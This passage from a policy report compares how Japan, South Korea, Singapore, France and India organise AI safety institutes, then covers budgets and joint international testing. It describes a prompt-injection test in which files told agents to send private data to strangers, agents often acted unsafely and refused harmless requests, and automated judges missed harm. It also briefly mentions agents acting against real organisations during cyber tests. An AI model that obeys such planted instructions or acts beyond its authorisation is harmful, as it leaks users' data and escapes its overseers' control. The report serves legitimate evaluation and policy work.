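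In April 2026, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the AI Safety Institute, concluded that the institute had not been able to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. It had also failed to steer its partners, the national research institutes, and only used their results. The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which the safety institute supplied to other countries under its own name. Contractors including NEC built a tool that automatically checks for harmful output. The institute also did not look for backdoors in models. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of people and money.

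The institute's supplementary budget has since risen from ¥380 million in fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion in fiscal 2025. At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses in the same document, the 2025 figure is about £44 million, or two-thirds of AISI's yearly budget. But supplementary budgets are one-offs, and part of this one pays for robot-safety research at another institute.

Staffing will take longer. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a body of about 200 people, like the British one. The April plan calls for 60 in its first year and 100 by fiscal 2028. To grow quickly, the Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend 13 officials for a year or two. They would make up more than a fifth of a 60-person institute. Borrowing officials is a sensible way to fill posts, but it doesn't make the institute more independent.

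The plan also has the institute testing frontier models for misuse, starting with new products from companies that have signed a memorandum with it. On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed requiring providers of powerful AI to take safety measures and report to the state. The duty would cover models that people could misuse for cyber-attacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. It would extend to foreign companies, with penalties only for those that failed to report or disobeyed an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The institute may soon need its testing skills, because the Japanese government would have to judge whether the reports were adequate.

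### A Korean laboratory and a Singaporean university

South Korea put its AI safety institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. The institute opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor of information security. On opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies agreed to cooperate with it on policy research, evaluation and development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

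Parliament gave the institute a legal footing a month later, in the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 12 covers the safety institute, as the contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows. According to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the act calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" an institute to research and analyse safety risks. The act therefore protects the function better than it protects ETRI's institute, because the minister could presumably designate a different one.

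South Korea's institute is also more a researcher than an inspector. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (September 2025), from the American think tank ITIF, proposed amending Article 12 so that the institute could test deployed systems in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. The institute held its first joint technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, and presented its work on red-teaming multimodal models (春夏冬, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*, 2026).

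Singapore placed its safety institute further from government. In May 2024 it gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University. Other accounts name the Infocomm Media Development Authority as the host, and Centre for Future Generations lists it as the parent. The two are easily confused because the authority funds the centre, helps run the testing and speaks for Singapore on AI policy, while the university houses the researchers. By September 2024 Singapore had already attacked a frontier model to find its weaknesses.

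### France and India share the work out

France had an AI evaluation centre, run by Inria and the measurement laboratory LNE, before it set up INESIA, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, in early 2025. INESIA is a network, and the government created no new legal entity for it. It links Inria and LNE with ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a team of government data scientists who study online platforms. Two offices steer it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the Prime Minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

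India announced a hub with partner institutions in January 2025. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry, and universities and other research organisations carry out its projects. France's INESIA looks similar, but its members already existed and have their own budgets, so the offices that steer them must persuade them. India's hub funds the projects and can stop paying for them. However, the hub itself is close to a minister, so only its partners are at a distance from the minister.

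| Host | Who directs | Who pays | Who does the work | Work so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: IPA, an arm's-length agency | A director, under a council led by the Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office and economy ministry | About 30 staff, five partner organisations, contractors | Guides, free test software, joint tests |
| South Korea: ETRI, a research institute | A director inside ETRI | Science ministry | Institute staff, with 24 partners at the start | Safety research, joint work with Japan |
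| Singapore: Nanyang Technological University | A director at the university | The state, through grants | University researchers, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority | Model attacks, joint tests, shared guide to testing |
| France: INESIA, a network | The Prime Minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | The state, mostly through the members' budgets | Staff of the four members | Cooperation on evaluation, seat in the international network |
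| India: IndiaAI Mission, with partner institutions | The mission, under the IT ministry | The mission | Universities and research groups | Funded tools for detecting bias and deepfakes |

France, South Korea, Singapore and Japan belong to the international network of safety institutes. The network met in India in February 2026, alongside a global summit, and published a paper on where its members agree about evaluation. However, India is not on J-AISI's list of the network's ten members.

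### Freedom, pay and staying power

The strongest argument for distance from government is scientific freedom. Officials needed only an instruction to stop CAISI's reports on American models. To silence a university centre, they would have to write a ban into its contract or threaten its next grant, and its professors could complain in public. This protection has limits, as AISI's restrictions on the persuasion study's transcripts showed.

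None of the five bodies has seriously tested this protection. They mainly publish guides, tools and joint exercise results, which give a minister little reason to interfere. CAISI got into trouble when it could say something important about a particular company's newest model. A Singaporean professor with the same finding might publish it, or might hold back for fear of losing future grants.

Advocates of distance from government also expect it to help with hiring. A university lets a scientist advise the state without giving up a professorship, but an arm's-length agency can have the same pay rules as a ministry. J-AISI complains that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit, and a committee of Japan's governing party asked in December 2025 for the power to pay specialists more. AISI got that power while inside an ordinary ministry. Ministers can exempt any of these bodies from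 the pay rules, wherever they place it.

Political agreement that the work is useful explains the survival of national AI safety institutes better than their placement does. Japan's institute has kept the same director under three prime ministers, while CAISI lost two directors in four months, but all three prime ministers came from the same party. South Korea's institute opened days before President Yoon declared martial law, and it outlasted his removal and the election of a rival, whose party already had a majority in the parliament that passed the AI Basic Act. AISI has no distance from government, and it has also survived three prime ministers, from two parties.

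Reusing existing organisations is cheap, which may be decisive for a small country. The 30 staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) can call on RIKEN, the country's leading research institute for natural science, and on specialists in communications, informatics and industrial technology whom J-AISI could not have hired. The need to coordinate these partners reduces the saving. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. Its partners asked for a regular forum where they could speak frankly.

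### Secrets, responsibility and influence

A network of agencies can fail even when each member does its job. Suppose a Japanese hospital buys a chatbot that passed the institute's test software, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice because the test questions missed the problem. One organisation may have written the questions and a contractor the software, while IPA signed the contract, the steering committee approved the project and the Cabinet Office paid for it. Each can show that it did its part. The public will blame the institute because its name is on the tool, but the institute may have no authority over the people who could fix it.

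The obvious remedy is to make one organisation responsible for each product, including its faults. Japan plans to map its partners' work, find the gaps and, if necessary, revise its agreements with them. It also wants the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the institute's work, with stable funding from that office and the economy ministry. That would give the institute a sponsor at the centre of government, but it would also add a third supervisor and require a change in the law.

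Handling secrets is harder when the work is done outside government. A university may have nowhere to store the intelligence behind a weapons test, and its foreign researchers can't see it. Japan wants to use its security-clearance system to decide who may read a document, but two organisations with different computer systems and information rules would still need a way to work on it together. This should be easier for France's INESIA, since its members include the cybersecurity agency and the Prime Minister's security secretariat helps to direct it. However, the secretariat's involvement also revives the worry that security officials will publish less.

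Developers also have secrets to protect, so a company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model with its filters off will want to know exactly who will have access to it. That is easier to establish for a single site than for five organisations. The governing party's committee wants developers to ask the institute to evaluate frontier models before release, but it accepted that the institute would at first have to rely on other organisations to carry out the evaluations.

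Distance also seems to weaken influence, but the Japanese case complicates this. Japan's institute has a standing link to twelve ministries, which is more than CAISI had when officials discussed Mythos. However, the institute had nothing urgent to tell the ministries. The link could become valuable once the institute can test models, if the ministries' representatives are senior enough to act on what they hear.

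A host at arm's length from government can still have conflicting interests. IPA, which hosts Japan's AI Safety Institute, began to provide investment and loan guarantees for semiconductors and AI in August 2025, so the institute could evaluate a product from a company that IPA supports. Japan's Cabinet Office also describes the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, a goal that would suit a growth ministry.

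### A body with its own statute

No country appears to have a fully independent statutory safety body, meaning a separate organisation created by law, with a protected head and control over its own findings. South Korea's act puts the institute under a minister. Japan's institute is only a unit inside IPA, which has its own statute. The EU AI Office applies a law but works for the Commission. The American bill to put CAISI into law would keep it in NIST.

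The Centre for Future Generations suggested in 2024 that the EU's AI Office might concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new institution, perhaps a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly.

Britain's National Audit Office, which checks public spending, is a useful legal model. Its head serves a single ten-year term and can be dismissed only if both Houses of Parliament vote for it. A parliamentary commission examines its budget, so the Treasury doesn't control its funding. It has a legal right to see the documents it needs. It cannot punish anyone, but it publishes its reports and a committee of MPs questions officials about them.

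An AI testing body on these lines would need several things:

- A legal right to test models and see the developer's own results, since a body that depends on permission is independent only of the government.
- A head with a fixed term and the final say over publication, and a duty on ministers to reply.
- Funding for several years at a time. At AISI's present rate, five years would cost about £330 million.
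- Secure premises, its own computers, cleared staff and freedom to set pay.

A body that tests companies would have less political protection than an auditor, which MPs protect because it helps them check the government. A legislature that hoped to attract those companies might let the body's budget shrink. A legal right to test models also would not override another government's request to withhold one.

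Independence would also make mistakes harder to correct. When AISI's agents acted against real organisations in July 2026, ministers could have ordered the institute to stop its cyber tests. Nobody outside a fully independent body could do that unless the law gave them the power. A sensible statute would let a minister halt an experiment that endangered the public, require the minister to give Parliament a written reason, and give the minister no say over whether the results were published.

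## Which combination suits which country

An independent testing body with its own statute still needs models to test, and a government cannot secure them by law if few developers sell in the country. Most other design choices also depend on factors a government may not control.

### What each choice needs

To test a frontier model before release, a government needs either the developer's goodwill or a legal right that the developer can't easily escape. Good work can earn goodwill. In 2024, some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. A government that relies on goodwill therefore has to hire skilled testers before it can expect access, and one that relies on law needs them to make use of the access it obtains.

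An institute that tests AI models for weapons risks needs a host with security-cleared staff and secure rooms. One with a broad mandate needs sector regulators as partners. It can measure whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in one language, but only a health regulator can tell hospitals to stop using it. To publish unwelcome findings, an institute needs some independence from ministers, or a law that limits what they can withhold.

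Some of these needs conflict. Hosts that can store intelligence securely are usually close to ministers, while the universities that can publish most freely can't store it. A body that wants to do secret work and publish its conclusions would need legal protection for publication.

| Combination | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing by agreement | Goodwill and skilled testers | Exists in the UK and US |
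| Testing and enforcement in one body | A market that developers want, and enough testers | Exists in EU law, with no confirmed compulsory evaluation by December 2026 |
| Tester with a legal right of access, advising a separate regulator | Risk limits set in advance, and a regulator that must respond | Proposed by British MPs |
| Broad mandate with support for sector regulators | Regulators with money and staff | Exists in Australia's plans |
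| Weapons tests in a body whose right to publish the law protects | Secure premises and a head whom ministers can't easily remove | Nobody has tried it |
| Countries that each test one subject and use each other's results | Comparable methods and reliable sharing | Proposed, with joint tests as a first step |

### Home state, large market or neither

A state where frontier developers are based can regulate how they build models as well as how they sell them. It can inspect their laboratories, demand access to models that never go on sale, and apply its rules to agents that escape during testing. A state that regulates only sales can do little of this. The US could do all of it but mostly doesn't, since CAISI still tests models by agreement with developers.

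The best combination for a country with major AI developers is probably a strong government testing team with a legal right of access, a regulator that must respond to the team's findings, and private auditors for the companies' internal practices. Such a country also most needs a law protecting the publication of results, because a government that wants its own companies to win has the most to gain from hiding a bad result. Strict rules might push developers abroad, but moving large data centres and thousands of staff would take years.

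A large market with few frontier developers can demand access as a condition of sale, as the EU does. Its size can also bring access before it uses its legal powers. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026), the EU said Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos after talks, and OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Commission could not yet compel either company, although both knew its powers would begin in August. A regulator suits this kind of state, provided it employs enough testers to check what companies tell it. The main gap is models that developers do not offer in its market.

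The UK lies between these cases and the smaller countries. A British law could secure access to products on sale in the UK, but a developer would lose less by leaving the UK market than by leaving the EU's. The UK therefore needs AISI to stay good enough that companies want its help, even if Parliament gives AISI a right of access.

A smaller country with no frontier developers has little to bargain with. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that much of the AI safety movement wrongly expects such countries to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier systems. He would rather these countries built resilience to misuse and guarded against losing economic power.

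Some of these countries want more influence than that. Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries, joined by the EU, that called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The signatories together form a very large market, which weakens Leicht's argument if they act as one. So far they have issued a statement, and a common law would be much harder to agree on.

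A founder can fund tests of open-weight models and of products already on sale before settling this dispute, because those tests are worthwhile whether or not the coalition succeeds.

### What 20 million dollars a year buys

Suppose a smaller country has US$20 million a year (about £14.9 million at the October 2026 exchange rate) for its safety body. This is twice CAISI's regular allocation and a little under a quarter of AISI's annual budget.

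AISI spends £66 million a year and has about 100 technical staff, which works out to £660,000 for each. At that rate, $20 million would support a testing team of about 23. But AISI's spending also covers grants and a large research programme, so a body that only tested models could afford more people.

A second estimate starts from salaries. In 2025 AISI advertised its most senior technical jobs at about £145,000, or $195,000. If pensions and payroll taxes add 30%, each tester would cost about $253,000. Thirty-five of them would cost $8.9 million, and 15 managers, lawyers and security staff at an assumed $150,000 each would cost another $2.3 million. About $8.9 million would be left for everything else.

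Computing would take only part of that:

- AISI's cyber ranges allow up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. Ten attempts on each of two ranges use up to 2 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 at an assumed average of $10 per million tokens. Testing 20 models this way would cost $400,000 a year.
- Renting 100 chips all year, to run open-weight models privately, would cost about $2.6 million at an assumed $3 an hour.

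Both prices are round guesses, and tokens for the most expensive models could cost several times more, but staff would still be the largest expense unless the team tried to train large models. Tests of local harms can be much cheaper. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of chip time for one speech-recognition study, which would cost around $60 at the price assumed here.

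The country could therefore employ between 23 and 35 technical staff, enough for good tests in perhaps two subjects. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations on a smaller budget, but it had NIST's support, classified facilities and agreements with the leading developers, which the $20 million would not provide.

A grant programme would need fewer people. If administration took 10% of the budget, $18 million would remain. AISI's Alignment Project raised £27 million and announced 60 awards, an average of £450,000 if those awards used all the money. With grants of that size, the country could fund about 30 projects a year. With grants of £200,000, the maximum in AISI's Systemic Safety Grants, it could fund 67 projects.

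A small country might not have many good research groups to fund. Canada's program awarded only about C$4.1 million in the first third of its term. The government could instead pay foreign researchers or join the Alignment Project, as Canada and Australia did. A contribution of $18 million would be about half of what that scheme had raised by February 2026. But a minister would then have nobody to ask if they needed to know within days whether a new model was dangerous.

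A standards unit would struggle to spend the money. Twenty specialists at an assumed $200,000 each, including payroll costs, would cost $4 million. Travel, workshops and consultants might add $1.5 million, and eight engineers to try out test methods, with their computing, might add another $2.5 million, for a total of $8 million. More staff would not give the country more votes, because ISO gives each participating country one vote on a standard. Standards work is therefore good value for a small country with well-prepared experts, although the standards are voluntary and can take about three years to develop.

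| Use of the money | What it buys each year | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Testing team | 23 to 35 technical staff, strong in about two subjects | Guaranteed access to new models, most weapons tests, outside research, work on standards |
| Grants | 30 to 67 research projects | Advice on a particular model, and practice in judging developers' claims |
| Standards unit | 28 specialists and engineers, for about $8m | Evidence about new models, and any power to make companies follow the standards |

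The unspent $12 million suggests that a small country should combine these functions. Fourteen testers would cost $12.4 million at AISI's rate per person. A standards unit of half the size would cost $4 million, and five grants of the average Alignment Project size would cost $3 million, for a total of $19.4 million. The testers could work on open-weight models and products in the country's own languages, and help regulators that have no AI specialists.

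A team of 14 would have to turn down most requests. In a 2026 paper summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's INESIA advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test would inform and what result would change it. It then advised starting with light tests and going deeper only if those find something. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES also points evaluators to existing public tests, many of which are included in the free tools Inspect and Moonshot. It warns them to check whether the best models already score so highly that a test no longer tells them apart.

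### The network's joint tests

The country would still know little about unreleased models, so it would need partners. The main group is NAAIMES, the international network of institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network took its present name in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator.

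The network's founding statement, from May 2024, commits members to little. It lists things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and developing tests together, but sets no specific goals or mechanisms, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The network has published three joint tests.

| Exercise | Led by | Design | Main lesson |
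|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One model, tested on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect | Members need to compare their methods before they compare scores |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with a separate strand on cybersecurity | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for cybersecurity | Two AI agents with simulated tools, in nine languages for fraud and leaks | Agents often behaved unsafely, and automated judges often missed it |

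*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. In the strand on fraud and leaks, each agent received 156 tasks in each language. Some were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group was vague, such as a request to send information to someone who shared a name with another contact. Two other AI models judged the agents' actions, and human annotators then checked every case.

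The larger agent, a closed model, passed about 46% of its tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed about 23%. Not all failures involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools in a vague task. Each agent tried each task only once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% in one language has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small gaps between languages could easily be due to chance.

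The results for the automated judges are more useful to a small testing team, which would be tempted to use them to save money. One judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They usually erred by being too lenient. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges treated the request as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that bought an automated test for a chatbot in one of these languages could therefore get a reassuring score that a native speaker would reject.

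The organisers said they mainly wanted to learn how to test agents. The exercise did that well but was less successful at spreading the ability to test. Adan and colleagues coded each member institute's role and found that the leading institutes also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks with their own tools, translated the tests and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no such record for Canada either, so wealth does not explain the pattern. The two institutes may have preferred these roles, but the documents can't show whether they did.

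Other members did run models. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises. The European Commission's AI Office was one of three members to run the agent tests on cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The US took no part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025. The network has since concentrated on written guidance and plans to cover agents next.

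### Dividing the work between countries

*AI Safety Institutes* suggested in 2024 that countries could specialise by region or by subject. CSIS argued that institutes which agree on their roles avoid paying for the same research twice. The workshop that Ziosi and colleagues summarised also discussed regional institutes, which could suit neighbours with similar languages and laws.

The budget example shows why this is attractive. Five countries with $20 million each could together employ between 115 and 175 technical staff, which is more than AISI was known to have in June 2026. If all five built their own cyber tests, they would duplicate each other's work on a small scale. Each could instead build expertise in its own subject, with one taking cyber-attacks, another fraud and another the long-term effects of companion chatbots. Developers would also benefit from dealing with one institute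 on each subject. CEPA, a think tank, has warned that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes if every government sets its own standards.

Countries already specialise to some extent in the joint tests, with Singapore leading on languages and fraud and the UK on cyber-attacks. On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Adan and colleagues want every participant in joint tests to be able to run the models directly and to lead at least one strand.

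The most serious objection to specialisation is that an ally can withhold what a country has stopped producing for itself. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI, so even a close ally with an excellent testing team can lose access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported a reversal in October, but a country that had closed its own cyber team could not have rebuilt it in a month. NIST also said in February 2026 that CAISI would advocate for US interests in the network's discussions, and other members do the same for their own countries, though they seldom announce it.

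Results are just as easy to withhold, sometimes for good reasons. Canada's institute argued in a 2026 paper for as much transparency as possible, but accepted that evaluators should withhold weapons-related data, cyber datasets and methods of bypassing safeguards. A careful ally might therefore tell a small country that a model is dangerous without showing the evidence. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, differences in legal mandates can also stop institutes from sharing data even when they want to. Shared testing systems would let countries interpret and build on each other's evaluations, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), but they could also expose sensitive details of national infrastructure to an adversary.

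Public reporting would reduce small countries' dependence on allies. At a meeting that President Macron convened on 9 November 2026, seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a text that would put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. A small country could read the directory for free, but companies would still have the same incentives to leave information out.

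Whether specialisation is safe depends mostly on the subject. It works well for fraud, local languages and companion chatbots, because a partner that doubts a result can repeat the test on an open-weight model or a product on sale. It is less suitable for early warning about unreleased models, because only those with access can check the result. Two countries could cover each important subject, so that a single refusal would not leave the others without evidence. Each country could also keep a few testers able to repeat an ally's published work. At AISI's cost per person, three testers would cost about $2.7 million of the $20 million.
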